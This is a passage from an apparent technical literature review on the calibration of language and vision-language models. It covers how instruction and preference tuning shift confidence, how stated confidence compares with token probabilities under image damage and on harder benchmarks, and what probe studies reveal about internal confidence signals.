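| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 0.103 → 0.223 | 0.245 |

According to the paper, tuning increased accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average. Mean ECE roughly tripled, from 0.062 to 0.193. These ECEs cover the probabilities of all four options, so they aren't comparable with ECEs for the chosen answer alone.

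The result was the same when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models for their confidence. Every tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model on all three measures they used: P(True), a percentage, and a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

A higher ECE could still come from a change in the answers. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by having the tuned model write an answer, then computing the average token probability of that text under both the tuned model and its base version. Accuracy is identical, so any difference in ECE comes from the confidence. Across three tuned models and five datasets, ECE averaged 0.37 with the tuned model's probabilities and 0.16 with the base model's, and it was lower with the base model in all fifteen cases.

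Some of this gain may be because a base model gives a lower probability to phrasing it wouldn't have chosen itself, which lowers its confidence whether or not the answer is right. The base models were also far from calibrated on Natural Questions and SQuAD, with ECEs between 0.21 and 0.32.

### Evidence on the other side

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) found a much less consistent effect. The models sorted 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories. Five of the eight tuned models had a higher ECE than their base models, and three had a lower one. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066 with tuning. The mean ECE across the eight pairs hardly changed, from 0.209 to 0.211.

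Llama 3.1 8B appears in both 2026 studies. Tuning raised its ECE on MMLU but lowered it on the voice-assistant requests, from 0.396 to 0.329. The base model's accuracy on those requests was 68.8%, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.312. The rest must come from underconfidence, and tuning can improve an underconfident model's ECE by making it more confident.

The study by Ganesh and colleagues is weaker evidence than the MMLU comparison. It tested calibration on one dataset and measured confidence as the probability of the whole generated label, which tends to be lower for longer labels. Tuning also reduced accuracy on this task in four of the eight pairs. Still, the result shows that tuning does not always harm calibration.

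Two broader studies of text models had similar results. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that tuning significantly worsened many confidence measures on multiple-choice questions but improved some on open-ended ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated on math problems when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first, so a base model is not always a good standard for judging a tuned one.

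### Why tuning can raise confidence

Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage of instruction tuning, trains a model to reproduce example responses token by token. The training target gives the token in the example a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The loss therefore keeps falling as the model's probability for that token approaches 1, even if another word would have worked equally well.

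Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, add a theoretical reason. They treat the questions in a later test as coming from a different distribution than the tuning data, and they borrow an upper bound on the error in that situation:

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on tuning data} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)} + \Delta + \dots$$

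Here $d$ is the number of features in the model's internal representation of the text, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. This value approaches zero when some features nearly duplicate others. $\Delta$ is the lowest combined error that one model can reach on both kinds of data, and the omitted term shrinks as the tuning set grows. Earlier work found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, which lowers $\sigma_{\min}$ and raises the bound.

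This argument is suggestive at best. A higher upper bound allows more error but doesn't cause it, and the derivation assumes that every pair of features follows a Gaussian distribution.

Their experiment is more convincing. They tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on the same instruction data with and without label smoothing, which moves a small share $\beta$ of the target probability away from the example token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the example token a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1. Smoothing reduced calibration error on MMLU with almost no effect on accuracy, which supports the idea that the all-or-nothing target contributes to overconfidence. It helped the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 much less than the 8B version.

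He and colleagues locate the problem in the difference between choosing an answer and choosing a format. They split the probability of a reply $y$ to a question $x$ into two factors, where $F$ is the format of the reply:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x).$$

Suppose a base model has a 40% chance of starting its reply with an option letter, and would choose (B) 70% of the time if it did. The raw probability of (B) is 28%, which looks underconfident, although 70% may be right. Ideally, instruction tuning would raise the 40% to nearly 100% and leave the 70% unchanged. He et al. found that tuning changes both, and that the change in how the model chooses among the answers makes it overconfident.

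Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, can add to the effect. He and colleagues measured Mistral 7B's confidence on MMLU through the two training stages that turned it into the assistant Zephyr. Confidence did not change during supervised fine-tuning but rose sharply during direct preference optimization (DPO). In a different pipeline built on Llama, confidence rose at both stages.

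The DPO loss depends on how much more the model favors the better response over the worse one than it did before DPO training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that a model can lower this loss by pushing the probabilities of the two responses further apart, and that nothing in the loss ties either probability to the chance that the response is correct.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers seems to have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on math problems, and the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so its scores could differ less between right and wrong answers.

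Scoring rules may encourage overconfidence. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats this point from earlier work.

The chat format separately contributes to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave tuned models a question and a proposed answer, placing the answer in either the model's turn or the user's. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in their own turn, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True) and 18 with stated percentages.

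### LLaVA and Qwen-VL before and after tuning

For images, the main evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 after Stage 1, which trains only the connector, and after Stage 2, which also tunes the language model. They also compared Qwen-VL with its tuned version, Qwen-VL-Chat. They took confidence from the token probability of the chosen option letter.

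The researchers sampled questions from seven visual question sets. Five already existed: MMBench and SEED-Bench, which broadly test perception and reasoning; MathVerse, which has math problems with diagrams; RealworldQA; and BilbaoQA2. The researchers made the other two. Creature has questions about the habits of living things, generated by GPT-4, and ScreenShot uses stills from films.

Across three models and seven datasets, ECE fell after tuning in 12 of 21 comparisons and rose in the other nine. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning does not significantly harm calibration, which is a fair reading of the ECEs.

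However, ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On MMBench, LLaVA-13B had 63.6% accuracy and 42.3% mean confidence after Stage 1, and 74.1% accuracy and 83.6% mean confidence after Stage 2. Its ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.101, but it went from 21 points of underconfidence to nearly 10 points of overconfidence. That shift matters more than the lower ECE to someone who uses the confidence score to decide which answers to check.

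The table below gives the same calculation for all 21 comparisons. Each cell is mean confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, before and after tuning. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Dataset | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | −9.4 → +1.6 | −21.3 → +9.5 | −13.8 → −0.7 |
| SEED-Bench | −0.3 → +0.9 | −8.1 → +14.0 | −2.2 → +1.9 |
| BilbaoQA2 | −5.5 → +8.0 | −20.8 → +8.5 | −2.0 → −8.2 |
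| RealworldQA | −8.1 → +5.2 | −8.6 → +13.1 | −3.7 → +3.9 |
| MathVerse | −0.3 → +19.9 | −10.6 → +21.6 | +5.3 → +13.9 |
| Creature | −13.8 → −2.3 | −15.1 → −0.7 | −15.0 → +15.3 |
| ScreenShot | −14.6 → +0.5 | −25.4 → +7.7 | +13.9 → +2.2 |

The models were underconfident in 19 of the 21 cases before tuning and overconfident in 17 after it. In 15 cases, they went from underconfident to overconfident. In ten of those, the tuned model was overconfident by at least five points. In the other five, it was overconfident by no more than four points, which is close to calibrated.

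Six cases don't follow the pattern:

- Both LLaVA models on Creature, and Qwen-VL on MMBench, became more confident but stayed slightly underconfident.
- On BilbaoQA2, Qwen-VL became more underconfident, because its accuracy rose by 12 points and its confidence by only 6.
- On MathVerse, Qwen-VL was already overconfident and became more so.
- On ScreenShot, it was already overconfident and became less so.

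Averages over the seven datasets show how much faster confidence grew than accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 45.4% → 60.5% | 38.0% → 65.4% | 0.100 → 0.096 |
| LLaVA-13B | 49.3% → 65.4% | 33.6% → 75.9% | 0.167 → 0.112 |
| Qwen-VL | 55.3% → 63.4% | 52.8% → 67.5% | 0.113 → 0.104 |

Higher accuracy explains part of the rise in confidence, since a model that has learned more should be more confident. It can't explain all of the rise, because on MathVerse LLaVA-13B's accuracy fell from 28.8% to 25.8% while its confidence rose from 18.2% to 47.4%. LLaVA-7B also became less accurate and much more confident.

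Temperature scaling corrects underconfidence with a temperature below 1 and overconfidence with a temperature above 1. Because tuning changes the sign of the calibration error, a temperature fitted beforehand would leave most of these models worse calibrated afterwards.

Some individual cells may be unreliable. The RealworldQA accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 questions and a standard error of around five points. For LLaVA-13B on MathVerse after tuning, the printed ECE of 0.197 and the 0.216 gap by which confidence exceeds accuracy can't both be right, because ECE can't be smaller than that gap. The tuned LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-13B also have exactly the same accuracy on MMBench and on SEED-Bench, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. These problems are unlikely to overturn a pattern that holds in most of the 21 cases, though the cases come from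 only three models and so aren't independent.

### What the models had learned before Stage 2

In the text studies, the model before instruction tuning is a base model. LLaVA-1.5 instead starts from Vicuna, which is already instruction-tuned. Stage 1 leaves Vicuna's weights frozen, so Stage 2 is a second round of instruction tuning, this time with images.

Vicuna was overconfident before it was trained on images. On MMLU, a text-only benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B had 37.5% accuracy at 58.9% confidence, and Vicuna-13B had 41.4% accuracy at 66.7% confidence. But after Stage 1, the LLaVA models built on them were underconfident on every image dataset tested.

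One reason may be that Stage 1 gives the language model little practice in using the connector's output. Chen and colleagues tested this indirectly by replacing the images with accurate text descriptions. After Stage 1, the models were far more confident with the descriptions than with the images, but after Stage 2 the difference was small. Tuning seems to have taught them to rely on images nearly as much as on text, which would raise their confidence on images whether or not they read them correctly.

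Format probably also played a part. LLaVA-13B's mean confidence on MathVerse was 18.2%, but the top choice among five options must get at least 20% if their probabilities add up to one. Unless many questions had more than five options, Chen and colleagues must have used raw probabilities, and the model was putting much of its probability on tokens other than the option letters. Some of the rise in confidence after Stage 2 would then come from the model learning to reply with a letter, which is the change of format that He and colleagues describe. That change is harmless by itself, but the overconfidence that followed is harmful because the probability of the chosen letter ended up higher than the accuracy.

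Qwen-VL is the closest match to the text experiments, because its developers started from Qwen-7B, a base model. It also shows the smallest shift of the three, from 2.5 points of underconfidence on average to 4.0 points of overconfidence. So the large changes in LLaVA may be due more to its staged training than to instruction tuning in general.

Training on images did not clearly harm calibration on text. Chen and colleagues compared four VLMs with text-only models from the same families on five text benchmarks. The VLM had the lower ECE in 13 of the 20 comparisons. LLaVA-13B was an exception, overconfident by 14.2 points on average, against 9.3 for Vicuna-13B.

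### Newer models and preference training

Chen and colleagues' models are from 2023. Later studies of VLMs, including Xuan and colleagues', test tuned models without their base versions, so they can show that a tuned model is overconfident but not that tuning caused it. No published study appears to compare the calibration of a newer VLM's base and tuned versions on images.

*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used preference training to make VLMs follow instructions better and hallucinate less, and uses it to teach a model when to refuse. There also seems to be no study that measures a VLM's calibration before and after ordinary preference training. He and colleagues saw a text-only model's confidence rise sharply during DPO, so this is an obvious experiment to run, especially since the LLaVA-1.5 models went through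 only supervised tuning.

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that miscalibration is more severe in multimodal models than in text-only ones, because a misread image can lead to faulty reasoning and a confident wrong answer. This is a reason to expect worse calibration, but it isn't a measurement of calibration before and after instruction tuning.

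Gemma 3 would be a good model to test first, since it accepts images and Google has released both base and tuned versions. On text, tuning raised the 4B model's ECE from 0.062 to 0.384, the largest increase in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports token-based ECEs between 0.30 and 0.58 for the tuned 4B model when it answered four sets of visual questions without reasoning. Running the base model on the same questions would show how much of that error existed before tuning.

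## Do a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities agree?

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities often disagree. In small open VLMs, token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence, which hardly varies from answer to answer. GPT-4o shows the same gap on three benchmarks, but stated confidence did better for several open models on hard exam questions. There is little evidence about free-text answers or answers that follow long reasoning, where token probabilities are probably least useful.

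### Why the two can differ

A model generates the digits of a stated confidence the same way it generates any other text, so they need not reflect the probability of its answer. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a dessert and assigns the answer "beignets" a probability of 0.55. That number is not in the text the model is continuing when it states its confidence. It can affect the digits only if the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, carry it forward and training has taught the model to use it.

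Training mostly teaches a model which numbers tend to appear where a confidence is stated. People who write down a confidence often choose a high round number, so a model that has learned from their text can produce a plausible "90" for almost any question. Ferdous describes stated confidence as a learned surface behaviour that larger models produce more fluently but not more truthfully.

Token probability can be low simply because the model could word the same answer in several ways. So when it disagrees with the model's stated confidence, telling which is better requires checking both against the correct answers.

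### Damaged photographs of food

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, ran this check on two open models of about two billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. He took 100 photographs from Food101, a collection of pictures of dishes, and had the models choose the dish's name from four options. Each model saw every photograph undamaged and with six kinds of damage, meant to imitate what goes wrong with phone pictures:

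| Damage | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (quality setting) | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Horizontal motion blur (radius) | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Low light, with added noise (share of original brightness) | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Glare (brightness multiplied by) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Rotation | 5° | 12° | 20° |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging (share of original size) | 50% | 30% | 15% |

That makes 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model. Token-based confidence is again the mean probability of the answer's own tokens.

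Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. The table shows how well each signal separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones in six of the conditions. The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals, which Ferdous computed by resampling the answers 2,000 times.

| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 (0.47–0.51) | 0.92 (0.86–0.97) |
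| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 (0.43–0.79) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 (0.50–0.75) | 0.96 (0.90–1.00) |
| Severe shrinking | 8 | 0.50 (0.30–0.70) | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) | 0.91 (0.80–0.98) |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 (0.54–0.80) | 0.62 (0.48–0.75) |

The paper calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions where the two intervals don't overlap: undamaged photographs, mild low light, mild shrinking and severe rotation. These are its weakest cases, because the model got 99 of 100 answers right in each. The AUROC therefore depends on where a single wrong answer ranks, and that answer may be about the same photograph every time. Resampling can't show how a different mistake would have ranked. Ferdous dismisses an AUROC of 1.00 for stated confidence on compressed photographs for this reason, and the 0.92 on undamaged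 photographs should be dismissed too.

The rest of his results are better evidence. The intervals also don't overlap for medium low light, severe motion blur, and medium and severe shrinking, and the model made five to eight mistakes in each of these conditions. So token probability is probably the better signal for this model, although the evidence comes from only 28 errors.

In severe low light, however, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while stated confidence fell by only 3 points and token-based confidence by 6. This condition accounted for 78 of the model's roughly 143 errors in the experiment. It is the only condition with enough errors for a fairly precise comparison of the two measures, and token probability had no advantage there. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, since neither measure would reveal the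 problem afterwards.

The SmolVLM results add less than the paper's title suggests because they don't compare stated confidence with token probabilities. In a pilot with three prompts, only one of the model's fifteen replies contained a readable confidence, so Ferdous asked it only for answers. Across 19 conditions, its token-based AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and the interval reached down to 0.5 in nine of them. In severe low light, its accuracy was 42% and its mean token probability was 84%.

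### A larger model and a compressed one

A day later, Ferdous published a comparison of three versions of Qwen2-VL on the same kind of test. Two of them use 4-bit compression, which stores each weight in less memory and lets a 7B model fit on the same 16 GB graphics card as a 2B model at the usual 16 bits. The figures are averages over the 19 conditions, but the AUROC averages exclude conditions with too few errors.

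| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a readable confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token-based | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The 7B model always stated a confidence, but in many conditions that confidence was nearly useless for spotting errors. Its AUROC was 0.60 or lower in eight conditions, including all three levels of low light. So the 2B model's poor stated confidence isn't just a result of its size.

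Ferdous also concludes that the gap between the signals widens as models grow. It does widen between the two 4-bit models, from 0.19 to 0.29, but the 16-bit 2B model has a gap of 0.39, larger than the 7B model's. Two sizes from one model family are too few to determine the direction of the trend.

Compression reduced the 2B model's accuracy by only 1.6 points but lowered its token-based AUROC from 0.95 to 0.80. Some of this drop may come from the format of the replies, though Ferdous did not test this. When the compressed model wrote only a bare label, he averaged over the whole reply, including the first token, whose probability partly reflects how likely the model was to skip the requested format rather than how confident it was about the dish. The AUROC of 0.61 for this model's stated confidence covers only the 64% of replies that contained a number.

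Calibration gives the opposite ranking for the 16-bit model, with an ECE of 0.011 for stated confidence and 0.053 for token-based confidence. As with the constant 60% on the twenty questions, a confidence of about 90% every time can be well calibrated and still useless for finding errors.

To test token probability in practice, Ferdous set a threshold at which each model answered 90% of the questions about undamaged photographs, then used the same threshold on damaged ones. The 7B model answered 39% of the questions in severe low light and 44% in severe glare, and got all of those right. The compressed 2B model answered 65% in severe glare, and 18% of those answers were wrong.

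The two studies report different accuracies for the 16-bit 2B model. In severe low light, it was 22% accurate in the earlier paper and 60% in the later one, but its average over the other 18 conditions was 96% in the earlier paper and about 92% in the later one. Both papers describe the same number of photographs, the same random seed and the same damage, and neither explains the difference.

Both studies also used a prompt whose sample reply ended in "Confidence: 85", which may have pushed Qwen2-VL toward its constant 90%. Ferdous lists this as a limitation. The later paper argues that the finding doesn't depend on one prompt because another prompt gave the same accuracy, but equal accuracy doesn't show that the confidences would have been equally uninformative.

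### Other benchmarks and larger models

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares token-based and stated confidence in seven models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Token-based confidence is the probability of the chosen option's label divided by the total probability of all the option labels. For stated confidence, the model picks an option, then writes a percentage for each option. The paper uses 50 for any percentage missing from a reply.

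On MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, three general tests of visual understanding, token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for all seven models. The next table adds ScienceQA (school science), AI2D (diagrams) and MMMU-Pro for four of the open models. Each cell gives the AUROC for token probability, then for stated confidence.

| Benchmark | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | InternVL2.5 4B | InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
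|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.93 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.69 |
| MMBench | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.89 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| AI2D | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.86 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.66 | 0.88 / 0.57 |
| ConBench | 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.61 | 0.83 / 0.65 | 0.86 / 0.36 |
| MMStar | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.44 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.44 / 0.58 | 0.32 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.72 |

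Token probability outperforms stated confidence in every comparison except the four on MMMU-Pro, the hardest benchmark, where stated confidence does better. Dang and colleagues conclude that neither signal is robust at every level of difficulty.

Some of these numbers look wrong, however. The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve both unscaled and rescaled so that a random ranking scores zero. A random ranking's area equals the model's accuracy, so that accuracy can be calculated from the two figures. On MMMU-Pro, it comes to 54% for InternVL2.5 4B and 37% for GPT-4o, and it is hard to believe that a 4B model outscored GPT-4o by that much. The reversal on MMMU-Pro may be real, but it needs to be replicated.

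On AI2D, GPT-4o has a token-based AUROC of 0.53 and an ECE of 0.549. Dang and colleagues attribute these scores to the difficulty of the task, but GPT-4o's implied accuracy is 21%, compared with 79% for MiniCPM-V 2.6. A mistake in matching GPT-4o's option labels to the answers is a more likely explanation than a failure of its token probabilities.

Qwen2.5-VL's stated confidence has an ECE of 0.376 on MMBench, which the paper calls severe overconfidence. But the model's implied accuracy is 88%, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.12, and the rest must be underconfidence. Filling in a confidence of 50 whenever the model didn't follow the template would have this effect. In that case, the stated-confidence column partly measures how often the model followed the template.

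GPT-4o's results on the other three general benchmarks show no such problems:

| Benchmark | ECE, token-based | ECE, stated | AUROC, token-based | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| ConBench | 0.123 | 0.084 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| MMStar | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Its stated confidence is better calibrated on all three, but its token probabilities better separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini shows the same pattern. The gap in discrimination therefore isn't limited to small open models, at least among models from 2024.

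The choice of measure may also explain why studies of text-only models disagree. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that one earlier study found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while another found token probabilities better for less common questions. The paper shows that changing the measure can change which method does better, even when the answers stay the same.

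Stated confidence and token probabilities are also harder to compare when they are collected separately. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) prompts the model for an answer with a stated confidence in one call and for a single option letter in another. The model may choose different options in the two calls, so the two scores may not be about the same answer.

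Token probabilities can also be high when a model answers incorrectly without really using the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined the fifth of each model's answers that depended least on the image. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models hallucinate about images, 25–30% of these answers were wrong but had above-median token confidence for most models. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, the share was 5–15%. A filter based on token probability would miss many of these mistakes.

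Many closed models don't return token probabilities, so a user may have only stated confidence. Ferdous notes that an earlier study of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus couldn't compare the two signals for this reason. Stated confidence can still be useful when the model is strong. Dang and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.88 and an ECE of about 0.06 on ScienceQA. They also combine the two signals into one score.

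### Long reasoning and free-text answers

In all the comparisons with numbers so far, the model chose among options it had been given, usually without much reasoning first. Reasoning makes token-based confidence harder to define. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives a common definition for an answer $\hat a$ of $L$ tokens that follows a reasoning trace $r$:

$$c = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(\hat a_t \mid x, r, \hat a_{<t}).$$

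The problem is that the probability is conditional on the trace $r$. If the trace ends with "so the angle is 40 degrees", the model will give "40" a probability near 1 as its final answer, even if it misread the diagram at the start. Any doubt would appear in the token probabilities of the earlier steps, which the formula leaves out. Averaging over the whole trace would include those steps, but also hundreds of tokens whose probabilities reflect only the choice of words.

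A result from text-only models fits this explanation. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three models of 7–8 billion parameters on MATH, a set of math problems, and prompted them to show their work before answering. The ECE was between 0.68 and 0.75 for the answer's token probability and between 0.15 and 0.36 for stated confidence. It is an open question whether VLMs that reason at length show the same reversal, which matters because most of the strongest models now reason before they answer.

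The problem of wording returns when answers are free text. Ferdous's test largely avoids it because the options in the prompt fix the name of each dish. He lists open-ended questions as untested.

*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) found that token probability consistently outperformed stated confidence in the VLMs it tested, and that stated confidence was too high. Checking whether several sampled answers agree often worked better still, which the paper attributes to comparing the answers' meanings instead of their words. On Qwen2.5-VL, though, token probability outperformed agreement. Token probability and agreement both need a threshold fitted on separate questions, and agreement also requires generating several answers to each question.

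### What happens inside text-only models

Two studies from 2026 look for the cause inside the model. Both are limited to text-only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their results suggest a hypothesis about VLMs but are not evidence about them.

Miao and Ungar had models answer each question 50 times to measure how often each model got it right. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict that accuracy, and a second probe to predict the confidence the same model stated when asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%, so the activations contain information about both.

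The weights of the two probes define nearly orthogonal directions in the model's activations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Comparing ten directions for each signal gave average angles of 76° to 80°, about what two random sets would give. So the model's activations contain a fairly good estimate of its accuracy, but the confidence it states depends mostly on something else.

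Miao and Ungar also report that asking a model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in a single reply makes the two directions oppose each other, with a similarity as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the change comes from the request rather than from any reasoning, because they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, whereas VLM studies usually ask for the answer first, so the effect may not apply to those studies.

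They then added a multiple of the confidence direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations, which raised its average stated confidence on MATH from 45% to 86%. Subtracting a multiple lowered it to 18%. This shows that the direction controls stated confidence and doesn't merely correlate with it. When they used the accuracy probe to choose the adjustment for each question, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B. The improvement comes from the probe, however, and anyone with access to the activations could report the probe's estimate directly.

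Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in the answers. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one in the conversation and asked for the rating again. They traced the source of the inflated confidence using the cases in which the model was much less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one.

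The model's preference for high numbers over low ones came from a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, nearly all of the ten most important were feed-forward blocks in the last third of the network. Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of this preference. The important components were largely the same on all three sets of questions, and a check on Qwen2.5-7B found a similar pattern. These components responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, mostly regardless of whether it was right.

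On PopQA, a set of factual questions, weakening these components reduced ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. But the Llama setting that reached 0.020 had a worse Brier score than a milder correction (0.161 against 0.146), so the stronger correction seems to have removed useful information along with the bias. The gains on MMLU were much smaller.

Other work supports the idea that models have information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. It also describes evidence that a model computes its confidence while writing the answer, stores it and retrieves it when asked, and that the stored value contains information the token probabilities lack. If so, stated confidence could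 sometimes be a better signal than token probabilities, as it was for Dang and colleagues' open models on MMMU-Pro.

No published study appears to have repeated either analysis on a VLM. The nearest result is behavioural. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, varying parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning left its stated confidence in what it saw almost unchanged in 64–73% of cases. Ferdous's results for Qwen2-VL also fit the hypothesis, since its token probabilities were informative while its stated confidence was nearly constant. The results in severe low light fit less well. The token probabilities carried little information there either, so teaching the model to report them faithfully would not have helped unless its activations reflected the darkness in a way the token probabilities did not.

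## Does confidence fall when the question gets harder or the image gets worse?

Stated confidence usually falls a little, but far less than accuracy. Most models in Xuan and colleagues' study seem to have been almost as confident on the questions they found hardest as on those they found easiest. Older models stayed confident even when noise and blur made their answers much less accurate. o3 is again the exception. Models from 2025 and 2026 can often recognise that a question has no answer, but they mostly say so only if the prompt invites them to.

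### Harder questions

Suppose a model states 95% confidence whatever the question. If it gets 80% of the answers right on one benchmark and 40% on another, its ECE is 0.15 on the first and 0.55 on the second. The difference comes entirely from accuracy, because the model's stated confidence is the same on both.

To see whether real models' confidence falls on harder questions, we need their mean confidence on each benchmark. Xuan and colleagues don't report it, but it can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE. For GPT-4.1, that upper limit is 97.1% on MMMU-Pro and 96.5% on MathVision, while its accuracy is 65.0% and 43.0%, respectively.

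The next table gives the same sum for all ten models over six scores: MMMU-Pro, the three parts of VideoMMMU, MathVista and MathVision. The right-hand column is calculated from published figures and is not a confidence that the researchers measured.

| Model | Accuracy, lowest to highest | Accuracy + ECE, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8–74.9% | 95.7–97.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 24.9–66.9% | 86.1–90.9% |
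| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 28.3–72.3% | 87.8–92.6% |
| InternVL3 78B | 34.2–66.7% | 90.8–95.9% |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | 39.6–59.9% | 81.0–88.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 30.5–62.0% | 87.9–96.3% |
| o1 | 40.3–72.7% | 87.3–95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 40.8–80.0% | 88.6–98.8% |
| o4-mini | 39.2–72.8% | 68.5–87.3% |
| o3 | 41.7–74.6% | 50.9–81.9% |

For the first eight models, accuracy varies by 20 to 44 points, while the ceiling on confidence varies by about 10 points at most. Qwen2.5-VL 72B has its highest ceiling, 98.8%, on MathVision, where it is least accurate.

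The ceiling can be too high. If $u$ is the part of the ECE that comes from underconfident bins, then

$$\text{mean confidence} = \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE} - 2u.$$

If 5% of the answers fell in a bin where the model was underconfident by 20 points, the ceiling would be 2 points above the true mean. Larger errors are possible but unlikely for GPT-4.1, whose measured confidence on the Vietnamese exam questions was also about 97%.

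A high ECE on a hard benchmark largely reflects low accuracy. On VideoMMMU, GPT-4.1's accuracy is 34 points lower on adaptation questions than on perception questions, and its ECE is 32 points higher. GPT-4.1 probably kept stating about 96% confidence on both types of question, so the higher ECE alone doesn't show that it became much worse at judging its answers.

Confidence may still fall slightly on harder questions, though. All ten models have a lower ceiling on mean confidence for the adaptation questions than for the perception questions. For the first eight models in the table, the ceiling drops by 2 to 8 points, while accuracy falls by 19 to 42. If the ceilings are close to the true means, these models' confidence does fall on harder questions, but by much too little.

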